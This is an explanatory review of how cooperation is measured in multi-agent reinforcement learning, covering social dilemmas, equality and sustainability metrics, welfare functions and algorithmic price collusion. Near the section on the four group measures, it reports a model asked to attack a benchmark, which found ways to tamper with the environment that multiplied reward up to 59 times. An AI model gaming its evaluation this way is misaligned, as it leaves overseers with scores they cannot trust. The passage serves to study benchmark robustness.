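# How cooperation is measured in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and how rewards and environments shape the result

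## What are these experiments, and why do simple learners end up defecting?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. To study cooperation, researchers train agents in a social dilemma, where each agent can gain by defecting but all of them prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They then measure how the trained agents behave. The dilemma may be a repeated two-player game with a table of four payoffs, or a simulated orchard where half a dozen agents pick apples. In both kinds of experiment, agents trained with the simplest learning methods usually end up in mutual defection, even when steady cooperation would have given every agent more reward.

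### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning with a single agent, the agent observes the state of its environment at each step and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, which is one run of the game from start to finish. Most researchers discount that sum by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.96, a reward 25 steps away keeps about 36% of its value. At γ = 0.5, it keeps almost none.

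Learning means changing the policy to increase the return. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into two families. A Q-learner, from the value-based family, keeps an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient learner directly adjusts the policy's numerical parameters (in a neural network, the weights). It estimates which small change in them would raise the return and takes a small step in that direction.

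A setting with several agents is called a Markov game. Each agent has its own actions and its own reward function, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions. Agents often see only part of the state. The definition does not require an agent's reward to include anyone else's, so an agent that learns to help others does so because helping raised its own return.

Learning side by side also breaks an assumption behind the single-agent methods, namely that the environment follows fixed rules. An agent can treat the others as part of its environment, and this is exact as long as the others are frozen. As Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out, it is incorrect for a training run in which every agent changes at once. An agent that makes the assumption anyway is a naive learner: it improves its own return while treating the other agents as fixed.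 Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update as follows. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected return when the two agents have policy parameters θ₁ and θ₂. Agent 1 then moves by

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₁,

where δ is the step size, and agent 2 does the same with its own return. Neither update has a term for how the other agent's parameters will move in response. That omission matters a good deal in a social dilemma.

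### The prisoner's dilemma

In the best-known social dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tested it in 1950 by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The payoffs have conventional letters, and research on learning agents commonly uses one of two sets of numbers for them.

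| What the player does | Letter | Standard payoffs | Negative payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | T (temptation) | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | R (reward) | 3 | −1 |
| Defects on a defector | P (punishment) | 1 | −2 |
| Cooperates with a defector | S (sucker) | 0 | −3 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. For repeated play, researchers usually also require that R be at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Both sets of numbers meet these conditions.

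With the standard payoffs, a player earns 5 − 3 = 2 more by defecting than by cooperating if the partner cooperates, and 1 − 0 = 1 more if the partner defects. With the negative payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, the gain is 1 in either case. So defection is the better move whatever the partner does. In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Under the standard payoffs, it leaves each player with 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

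### What repetition changes

Repetition allows a player to base each move on what the partner did earlier. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it because there is no later play to influence. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Flood and Dresher's colleagues knew they had a hundred rounds, but they did not defect throughout. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming that the game continues after each round with probability γ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes little mathematical difference whether γ is a chance of continuing or a discount on later payoffs. A learning agent's discount factor can therefore represent the expected length of the game, with γ = 0.96 corresponding to 25 rounds on average.

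Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects for ever after. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Cooperating with such a partner in every round brings R + γR + γ²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − γ). Defecting brings T once and P from then on, or T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 2/4, so permanent retaliation sustains cooperation when the discount factor is at least 1/2. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives the same threshold for a learner facing a grim-trigger partner. Above it, the best reply is grim trigger, and below it, the best reply is always to defect. A patient agent with γ = 0.96 is well above this threshold, since cooperating throughout is worth 75 and defecting is worth 29.

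Tit-for-tat is the milder and more famous strategy. It cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the partner's previous move. Because it forgives, it needs a more patient partner. Someone who defects on tit-for-tat can cooperate in the next round, take the payoff S once, and find tit-for-tat cooperating again. This opens up a way of playing that grim trigger rules out, which is to alternate between defecting and cooperating and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Over each pair of rounds the alternating player gets T + γS, where a steady cooperator gets R + γR. Tit-for-tat therefore deters alternation only if

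γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 for the standard payoffs. There is no third deviation to check, since tit-for-tat reacts to the last move and nothing else. At γ = 0.6, between the two thresholds, cooperating with tit-for-tat for ever is worth 7.5, defecting for ever 6.5, and alternating about 7.8. With the negative payoffs both formulas happen to give 1/2, so results from the two versions of the game are not interchangeable even at the same discount factor.

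These thresholds show that cooperation can last between self-interested players, but they don't imply that it will. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, at every value of γ. The folk theorem in game theory shows that sufficiently patient players have equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all. Tit-for-tat isn't an especially stable one. If one of two tit-for-tat players defected once, the other would do better to ignore it than to retaliate as the strategy requires. The equilibrium that a pair of learners reaches depends on where they start and how they learn.

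### Why naive learners miss the cooperative equilibrium

At the start of training, two learners might each cooperate half the time, regardless of what happened before. Under the standard payoffs, an agent facing such a partner averages 1.5 per round by cooperating and 3 by defecting. More generally, if the partner cooperates with a fixed probability q, defecting earns 1 + q more than cooperating, which is always between 1 and 2. The discount factor doesn't change this, because defecting now doesn't make the partner any less likely to cooperate later. Both learners therefore shift towards defection. Each then faces a partner who defects more than before but still doesn't retaliate, so defecting still earns more.

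Retaliation makes cooperation more rewarding than defection, but a naive learner responds only to retaliation already in its partner's policy. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) calculate how much retaliation is needed. In their version of the game, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. (Setting b = 2 and c = 1, then subtracting 2 from every payoff, gives the negative payoffs.) Each player has two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly the player reciprocates.

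Let x₁ be the share of rounds in which agent 1 cooperates over the long run. Agent 2 then cooperates in a share x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁ of rounds, and agent 1 earns bx₂ − cx₁ on average. Each unit increase in x₁ lowers agent 1's average payoff by c directly and raises it by br₂ through agent 2's response. Cooperating more therefore benefits agent 1 only if r₂ > c/b, and below that threshold the gradient lowers both of agent 1's probabilities. For the negative payoffs the threshold is 1/2, so agent 2 must be more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. A partner whose p and q are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 meets this condition one time in eight.

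The formulas can be worked through by hand for two learners that both start at p = q = 0.5, with b = 2, c = 1 and gradient steps of size 0.1. The first step lowers both agents' p and q to 0.45. After that, q falls faster than p because defections become more common, so the response to a defection has a growing effect on the payoff. After nine steps, q is zero and p is about 0.27. The agents reciprocate a little by then, but r = 0.27 is well below 1/2, and with q at zero their cooperation dies out. Once neither agent cooperates, how each would respond to cooperation doesn't affect its payoff, so p stops changing and learning ends.

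Wolfe and Plotkin average payoffs over an endless game, so the distant future counts as much as the present. The learners still defect, so impatience is not the cause.

Foerster and colleagues got the same result by experiment, with richer policies. Each of their agents had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They set γ to 0.96, far above what either grim trigger or tit-for-tat needs, and trained pairs of naive learners 50 times with the negative payoffs. At the end of training the average reward per step was −1.98, compared with −2 for permanent mutual defection and −1 for two tit-for-tat players. The average was also −1.98 when the learners estimated their gradients from sampled play instead of computing them exactly, so noisy estimates don't explain the defection.

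Simple learners tend to drift towards defection, but there are exceptions. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 selfish gradient learners with random starting strategies, all playing one another. When every agent had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended close to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that nearly always returns cooperation and, at their payoffs, forgives about half of all defections. This happened because the slow learners were still likely to return cooperation after the whole population had mostly stopped forgiving defection, and with enough such partners, cooperating became the better choice. Small random disturbances to the updates also kept a population with uniform rates from ending in defection, though an isolated pair of learners with the same disturbances still fell into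 mutual defection. Pairs that use a different algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes settle on cooperation, depending on the payoffs. Other methods replace naive learning with opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns.

### Harvest and Clean Up

In a sequential social dilemma, an agent cooperates through its behaviour over many steps in a simulated world, rather than by choosing one of two moves in a payoff table. The agents have to learn to move around and gather food at the same time as they learn how to treat one another. Two of these worlds, Harvest and Clean Up, appear throughout the research. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built both as grids with five agents. Each agent sees a 15-by-15 window around itself and earns a reward of 1 for every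 apple it eats.

In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.05 if at least three apples remain within two squares of it, 0.02 if there are two, 0.005 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. A patch that the agents have picked bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Cooperating means holding back, but an agent that leaves the last few apples gives up a guaranteed reward, and another agent may well eat them.

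In Clean Up, agents have to clean a river to keep apples growing in an orchard some distance away. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode begins past that point, so no agent can eat until one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward by itself, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that an agent has to leave the orchard to do it because it works only at close range. The others can stay behind and eat the apples that result.

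The details vary between versions. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a beam that takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the agent that fires it. In Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments, Clean Up has seven players, and the beam removes whoever it hits from the game for 50 steps. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes Melting Pot's version of Harvest as also having seven agents, who share four large and two small patches of apples.

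Hughes and colleagues trained selfish agents with A3C, a standard method that combines a policy gradient with value estimates. Each agent's reward depended only on its own apples and fines. These agents also failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game.

Agents can reach a good outcome for the group in more than one way. *Gossip Agents* (2026) recounts earlier work on a version of Harvest in which agents could use a beam to remove one another from play for a while. Late in training they used it to thin out their rivals, and the apples lasted because fewer agents were left to pick them, not because any had learned restraint. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, found that even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better, Q-learners can go on cooperating most of the time if they start with optimistic estimates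 and explore too rarely. With b = 2 and c = 1, this happens only when they explore on fewer than about 29% of their moves. A high cooperation score alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause is the learner, the reward or the environment.

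## What counts as a cooperative outcome?

A cooperation score also depends on what the experimenters decided to count. Du and colleagues reviewed the measures in use and found "little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness". In the work they cover, researchers agree that the collective return, the sum of all agents' returns, is important, but most add measures of their own. Many of these measures apply to only one game, such as the amount of waste cleared in Clean Up or the share of collected coins that match the agent's own colour in the Coin Game. Others count how often agents use a mechanism that the researchers introduced, such as an action that gives reward to another agent.

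These measures rely on at least five different ideas of cooperation. The first is that an agent cooperates when it picks the action labelled "cooperate". Actions in a simulated world have no such label, so researchers have to assign it. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent in Harvest as cooperating if it leaves apples alone where few remain. The second idea is that a group cooperates when its collective return is high. The third is weaker and requires only that the outcome be Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Some researchers instead require an equal outcome. Others judge the policy rather than the outcome, and require it to reward cooperation and respond to defection, which is called reciprocity.

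Two tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs satisfy all five, which makes the game convenient but also makes the differences among the five easy to overlook.

### Where the criteria disagree

Raising the temptation payoff is enough to separate most of them. With T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the order T > R > P > S still holds, so defection is still the better move in a single round. But two players who take turns exploiting each other now average 3.5 each per round (7, 0, 7, 0 and so on), more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. The table compares four long-run patterns of play. Its equality column uses a measure defined below, which is 1 when all agents earn the same.

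| Pattern | Cooperative moves | Average payoffs | Sum | Equality | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100% | 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 | No |
| They take turns exploiting | 50% | 3.5 and 3.5 | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| One always exploits the other | 50% | 7 and 0 | 7 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Both defect | 0% | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | No |

Counting cooperative moves ranks the first pattern highest, although both players would rather take turns. Taking turns and permanent exploitation score the same on both the count of cooperative moves and the sum of payoffs. A measure of equality separates them, but it also gives mutual defection a perfect score.

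The extra condition on repeated play excludes this case, and Demir and colleagues include a strict version of it, 2R > T + S, in their definition of a social dilemma. The standard payoffs satisfy it, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so mutual cooperation gives the highest sum of payoffs. But exploitation can still be Pareto-efficient under this condition. If one player always defects and the other always cooperates, the standard payoffs give them 5 and 0 per round, and any change would lower the defector's payoff.

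Reciprocity raises a different problem because it concerns what an agent would do in situations that may never come up. A player who always cooperates and one who plays tit-for-tat will each cooperate on every move against a copy of itself, and over 100 rounds at the standard payoffs every player earns 300. No statistic computed from these records can distinguish the two policies, so a claim about reciprocity needs a test in which somebody defects. Against a partner who always defects, the unconditional cooperator earns 0 and the partner 500, while tit-for-tat earns 99 and the partner 104. A partner who is still learning would find that defecting earns more than cooperating against the first player but not against the second.

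Reciprocity does not guarantee a good outcome either. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they then take turns exploiting each other, because each copies the other's last move. At the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, this lowers their average payoff per round from 3 to 2.5. If T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, is 7 instead of 5, the same accident raises the average to 3.5.

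Learned policies can also differ in ways that returns barely show. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) studies pairs of agents that can predict how the other will play against them. Each agent learns how often to act on its prediction, and how to respond to predicted cooperation and to predicted defection. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma with T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0, trained agents came close to full cooperation. The better-off agent of each pair averaged 29.19 and the other 28.74, but their policies were far less alike than their payoffs. Both nearly always cooperated when they predicted cooperation. However, the better-off agent often defected when it acted without a prediction, which was rare, while its partner ignored its predictions more often and frequently cooperated even when it predicted defection. The better-off agent was therefore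 taking a small advantage of its partner's leniency.

### Four measures of group behaviour

For simulated worlds, many researchers use four measures from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. That paper introduced the game now called Harvest, and it argues that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives. Suppose N agents play an episode of H steps, and let Gᵢ be the undiscounted return of agent i. Then

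efficiency = (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / H,

equality = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Gᵢ − Gⱼ| / (2N · Σᵢ Gᵢ),

sustainability = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N,

peace = (N · H − steps that agents spend removed from play) / H.

Here tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward. Researchers average all four measures over many episodes.

Efficiency is the collective return per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, calculated here by comparing the returns of every pair of agents. Sustainability measures whether the food lasted. Agents that eat at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode score about 500, and agents that strip the orchard early score much less. Peace is the average number of agents in play, so it equals the total number of agents when none are removed.

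Two outcomes in Clean Up can have the same collective return but different equality. Suppose one of five agents spends the whole episode cleaning and earns 0, while the other four earn 25 each. The collective return is 100. Four pairs of agents differ by 25, and the double sum counts each pair twice, which gives 200. Dividing this by 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.2, so equality is 0.8 even though one agent earned nothing. If the five agents shared the cleaning and earned 20 each, the collective return would still be 100, but equality would be 1.

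Equality can be as high as 0.8 in a group where the agent doing all the work gets nothing and the other four get 25 each. Returns of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 have the same total and the same equality. The smallest individual return distinguishes these groups, since it is 0 in the first and 10 in the second, compared with 20 when all five agents earn the same. Exclusion also gets harder to detect from equality as groups grow. When one agent out of N earns nothing and the rest earn the same amount, equality is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 for ten agents. When a single agent takes everything, equality is 1/N, not zero.

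The other formulas have gaps too. The cleaner in the example never receives a reward, so its tᵢ is undefined and the programmer has to decide how to handle it. Sustainability rises whenever rewards come later. If each agent ate only one apple, at step 900, the group would score 900, far above a group that ate steadily. Peace counts only removals, so if the beam deducts points instead of removing its target, peace stays at its maximum however often the agents fire.

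Perolat and colleagues' own experiment is the best argument for reporting the measures together. They trained independent Q-learners with neural networks in Harvest, where agents could fire a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. At first the agents wandered at random, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. After about 900 episodes the agents had become good at harvesting and began to destroy their own food supply. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random, and in a typical episode no apples were left after about 500 steps. From about episode 1,500 they learned to shoot one another, first when apples were scarce and later even when they were plentiful. Efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their starting levels, while peace kept falling. The beam helped by thinning out rivals, as the previous section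 described, and without it the trained agents harvested much less sustainably.

The group's collective return was nearly the same at two points in training, once when the agents were harmless beginners and once when they were in constant conflict.

In another run, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out, harvested sustainably inside it and earned more reward than they did. Inequality also rose on maps where walls made it easier to keep others away from the apples. In these cases the apples lasted because some agents had lost access to them.

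The equality formula breaks down when returns can be negative. With returns of 30 and −20, the total is only 10 and the formula gives −1.5. With 20 and −30, the total is negative and the formula gives 3.5, well above the intended maximum of 1. Negative returns are common in versions of Clean Up where cleaning deducts one point and a penalty beam deducts 50. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used such a version with ten agents and recorded equality as low as −15.9. A value that low mostly reflects a total close to zero, so it makes no sense to average it with ordinary scores between 0 and 1.

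Even so, the four measures can carry information that the collective return lacks. In Gallego's experiment, a large language model wrote the program that controlled all ten agents and then revised it three times. Before each revision it received either the average reward alone or the average reward together with the four measures. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the measures raised efficiency in Clean Up from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54. Gallego argues that too little cleaning and too much cleaning can produce the same total reward but call for opposite corrections. Too little cleaning lowers sustainability because the apples run out, while too much lowers equality because many agents give up reward to clean and few harvest. In Gathering, a simpler apple-picking game without this ambiguity, the two kinds of feedback did about equally well, at 4.59 and 4.58. These results fit the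 explanation, but each setting had only three independent runs, and the ranges of efficiency in Clean Up overlapped.

Gallego also asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to attack the test. It found five ways to tamper with the simulated environment, some of which multiplied the reward by up to 59 while also improving the social measures. A policy that cheats can therefore score well on all the measures at once.

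### When the order of rewards matters

Of these measures, only sustainability depends on when agents receive their rewards, and it doesn't depend on which agents receive them. That's a problem in games where cooperating means taking turns. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) presents such a game, in which n agents compete for one prize in every episode. An agent that reaches the prize alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets a small fixed amount, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The best fair arrangement is for each agent to win once in every n episodes.

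Earlier work on such games often used the ratio between the lowest and highest total payoffs. A ratio near 1 is meant to indicate fairness, but researchers compute it only over agents that earned something, so an agent that never wins is left out. The ratio also doesn't reflect the order of wins. If two agents, A and B, win in the order A, A, A, B, B, B, each earns 300, the same as if they had alternated.

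Papadopoulos and colleagues propose six measures of alternation to report alongside the usual ones. For every window of n consecutive episodes, one of these measures multiplies the number of episodes with a sole winner by the number of different agents that reached the prize, then divides by n². With n = 2, strict alternation between A and B scores 1 in every window. In the sequence A, A, A, B, B, B, the four windows where the same agent wins both episodes score 0.5 and the middle window scores 1, for an average of 0.6.

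The researchers then trained Q-learners in groups of two to ten and compared them with agents that moved at random. Payoff fairness was often above 0.9, but the trained agents did worse than the random ones on all six measures of alternation. With three agents and no memory of earlier episodes, random agents scored 0.545 on the measure just described and Q-learners scored 0.200. A deep Q-network, which estimates the same values with a neural network, scored 0.197.

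The comparison with random play is perhaps the more useful part of this work. Agents that choose at random also score high on fairness, so one can't tell from a payoff ratio, even one of 0.9, whether agents took turns. The experiment doesn't show that learning agents can't take turns, because it used simple learners on purpose.

### Several cooperative outcomes

In the prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs, it is clear which action is cooperative. Some other games have several outcomes that could reasonably be called cooperative, and different outcomes are best for different agents. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies a repeated game of this type called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the one who prefers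 Bach gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

Which outcome is best for the pair depends on the rule used to combine their interests, which economists call a welfare function. The utilitarian rule adds the two payoffs, the egalitarian rule takes the smaller one, and the Nash rule multiplies the two players' gains over what they would get without agreement (here, zero).

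| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Alternate between them | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Each rule selects a different outcome, and all three outcomes are Pareto-efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, however, all the rules select mutual cooperation.

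Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with LOLA, an opponent-shaping method from Foerster and colleagues in which each agent accounts for its effect on the other's next learning step. In self-play, where agents played the partners they had trained with, average payoffs over 40 runs were 2.69 and 1.34, and nearly every pair had settled close to one of the three outcomes in the table. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, average payoffs fell by about half, to 1.30 and 0.70, because agents that had learned different arrangements often failed to coordinate.

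Their other method adapted tit-for-tat to simulated worlds. The agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes, and it switches to punishment when its partner defects. When separately trained agents both used a utilitarian welfare function, they got 3.87 and 0.97. When both used one that penalises unequal payoffs, they got 2 each. When a utilitarian agent was paired with an inequality-averse one, each kept following a reasonable welfare function that the other did not share, and both got 0. Neither was defecting in the ordinary sense, and neither could gain from the mismatch.

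*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), a later paper by the same group, calls this normative disagreement. In its experiments, separately trained LOLA agents all cooperated with one another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the failure in Bach or Stravinsky comes from the choice between outcomes and not just from unfamiliar partners. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues also built a version of the Coin Game where the most productive arrangement favours one player, and the tit-for-tat agents sometimes treated a partner's attempt at a fairer division as defection and punished it.

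Any single welfare function would favor one side of the disagreement, so the paper scores a pair of policies under each welfare function in the experiment, as a share of the best possible result, and keeps the highest score. Always Bach and always Stravinsky both count as complete success, and failing to meet counts as zero. This is a sensible way to detect breakdown, but by design it doesn't measure whether the agreement was fair.

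The researchers tried to fix this by giving each agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. When an agent notices that its partner follows a different function, it draws again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that no function in the set could explain. Pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. But flexible agents can be exploited. An agent that accepts either of two functions will end up following its partner's favourite if the partner accepts no other. The problem is also likely to be harder outside a laboratory, because these agents knew each other's reward functions exactly and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable welfare functions by hand.

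Chicken is another game with this difficulty. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Hutter's version, both get 30 if they both swerve and −30 if they both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. Going straight is the better choice against a driver who swerves, just as defecting is against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, but swerving is better against a driver who goes straight. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves.

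Hutter trained agents to play Chicken, with 100 runs of 1,000 learning steps per configuration. Naive learners always ended with one agent swerving and the other going straight, for an average payoff of 20 per agent. LOLA agents, which predict how their opponent will learn, have an additional setting for how large a learning step they expect from that opponent. When Hutter computed the LOLA update exactly, middling values of this setting made mutual swerving the most likely result. But the usual implementation uses a simpler approximation of the update, and with a high setting, this led both agents to go straight and receive −30 each, the worst outcome for both.

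When both agents are going straight, each would do better to swerve, and a naive learner would adjust in that direction. A LOLA agent predicts that its opponent will make this adjustment in the next step, so it keeps going straight, and the opponent does the same. Stable Opponent Shaping, a related algorithm designed to prevent this kind of overconfidence, failed in the same way under the same conditions.

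The failure depends on combining a crude approximation with extreme settings, so LOLA doesn't generally fail this way in Chicken. The difference between games is more informative. The same agents cooperated reliably in the prisoner's dilemma, which has one cooperative outcome, but in Chicken an agent with a higher setting than its opponent could make the opponent swerve nearly every time. Success in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence about games where the agents also have to settle who gives way.

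### Agents with unequal rewards

Equality is hard to interpret when the agents differ. Suppose ten agents in Harvest share 1,000 apples, and an apple is worth 0.5 to five of them and 1.5 to the other five. If every agent eats 100 apples, half of them earn 50 each and half earn 150. Equality is 0.75 although all ten behaved identically. For all ten to earn the same amount, the low-reward agents would have to eat 150 apples each and the high-reward agents 50. Equality would then be 1, but the collective return would fall from 1,000 to 750. The highest collective return, 1,500, comes from giving every apple to the high-reward agents.

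Demir and colleagues show that comparing raw rewards can mislead even in a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, one of two prisoners has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to the sentence whatever happens. If that prisoner defects on a cooperating partner, the defector gets five years and the partner gets three. An agent trained to reduce the gap between their sentences would treat the defector as the wronged party.

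They then tested this in simulated worlds. In Harvest, five agents got 0.5 per apple and five got 1.5. Inequity aversion changes the rewards to penalise an agent for earning more or less than the others. Under it, the low-reward agents incurred such large penalties for earning less that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents ate the remaining apples. A related method penalises agents for straying from a target ratio between their own reward and everyone else's. With this method, both types fired the beam that removes other agents from play equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of play. The researchers conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward agents, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap.

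They instead measure each agent against its own possibilities. They rescale a running total of the agent's recent rewards so that the lowest value it has experienced becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In the prisoners' example, the same kind of rescaling gives both prisoners 0.67 when they cooperate, and gives the defector 1 and the victim 0 when one exploits the other. In Harvest, the difference in time out of play between the two types disappeared, and average returns rose. In a Coin Game with one high-reward and one low-reward agent, the modified form of inequity aversion led both to collect only their own coins.

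The evidence for rescaling is a little weaker than these results suggest, because the main experiments combined it with two other changes. They gave different types of agents different weights on the social part of their reward, and they replaced full knowledge of everyone's rewards with local estimates. Rescaling can also mislead, because the range comes from the agent's own experience. An agent that others had always kept away from the food would have a low maximum, so it could appear to be doing well by this measure. The objection to raw equality doesn't depend on whether rescaling works.

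### Whose welfare is counted

Every measure so far covers only the agents in the game, but their cooperation may come at the expense of others. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make, to ten buyers who each value it at 4. Each seller can charge 3 or 2. If both charge 3, they split the buyers and earn 15 each. If both charge 2, they earn 10 each. If only one charges 2, that seller gets all ten buyers and earns 20, while the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 20, R = 15, P = 10 and S = 0, and the cooperative move is to keep the price high.

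When the sellers cooperate, their collective return rises from 20 to 30 and their equality is 1. The buyers' gain, the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, falls from 20 to 10. The total for all twelve parties stays at 40, so the sellers' cooperation, known in competition law as collusion, only moves 10 from the buyers to the sellers. If the higher price also drove some buyers away, the total would shrink.

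Economists have tested whether learning agents collude without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had competing Q-learners repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms could not communicate, and each learned only from its own profit. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other. The other cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the following rounds.

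That tests reciprocity in a way that self-play alone can't, and the algorithms passed. They responded to defection, then returned to cooperating, and earned more together than they would have by competing. A benchmark that scored only the sellers would count this as a success.

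## How can one tell that an environment contains a social dilemma, and how severe it is?

If helping the group also earns each agent the most reward, a high cooperation score shows only that the agents learned the task. When a game has a payoff table, researchers can tell from four numbers whether agents have an incentive not to cooperate. In a simulated world, nobody knows the payoffs in advance, so researchers have to train agents, play them against one another and measure what each kind of agent earns.

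### From a simulated world to a payoff table

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, proposed the test that later work builds on. The researcher picks two sets of policies with no overlap, one to represent cooperation and one to represent defection. Pairs of policies from these sets then play whole episodes. The average return of a cooperator who meets a cooperator becomes R, that of a defector who meets a cooperator becomes T, and S and P come from the other two pairings. The world is a sequential social dilemma, for these two sets of policies, if

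R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S (or both).

The last condition gives agents a motive to defect. If T > R, an agent does better by defecting when the other cooperates, which Leibo and colleagues call greed. If P > S, an agent does better by defecting when the other defects, which they call fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both. Chicken has only greed (for example, with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 0). Stag Hunt has only fear. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone (for example, with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), so a hunter has a reason to defect by going after the hare only if they don't trust their partner to cooperate.

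Leibo and colleagues ran the test on two environments. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. They measured defection as how often an agent fired while both were in play. They took aggressive policies from agents trained where apples were scarce and removals long, and peaceful ones from agents trained where apples were plentiful and removals short. They then paired these policies against each other at many settings of scarcity and removal time. Most settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma gave a prisoner's dilemma. In Wolfpack, where two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by at the capture, different settings gave all three games. Some settings gave no dilemma, so one needs to know an environment's parameters, not just its name, to tell whether it contains one.

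The payoff table also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Gathering and Wolfpack can both reduce to a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering, where aiming the beam is the difficult skill, and less in Wolfpack, where the difficult skill is hunting together.

### More than two agents

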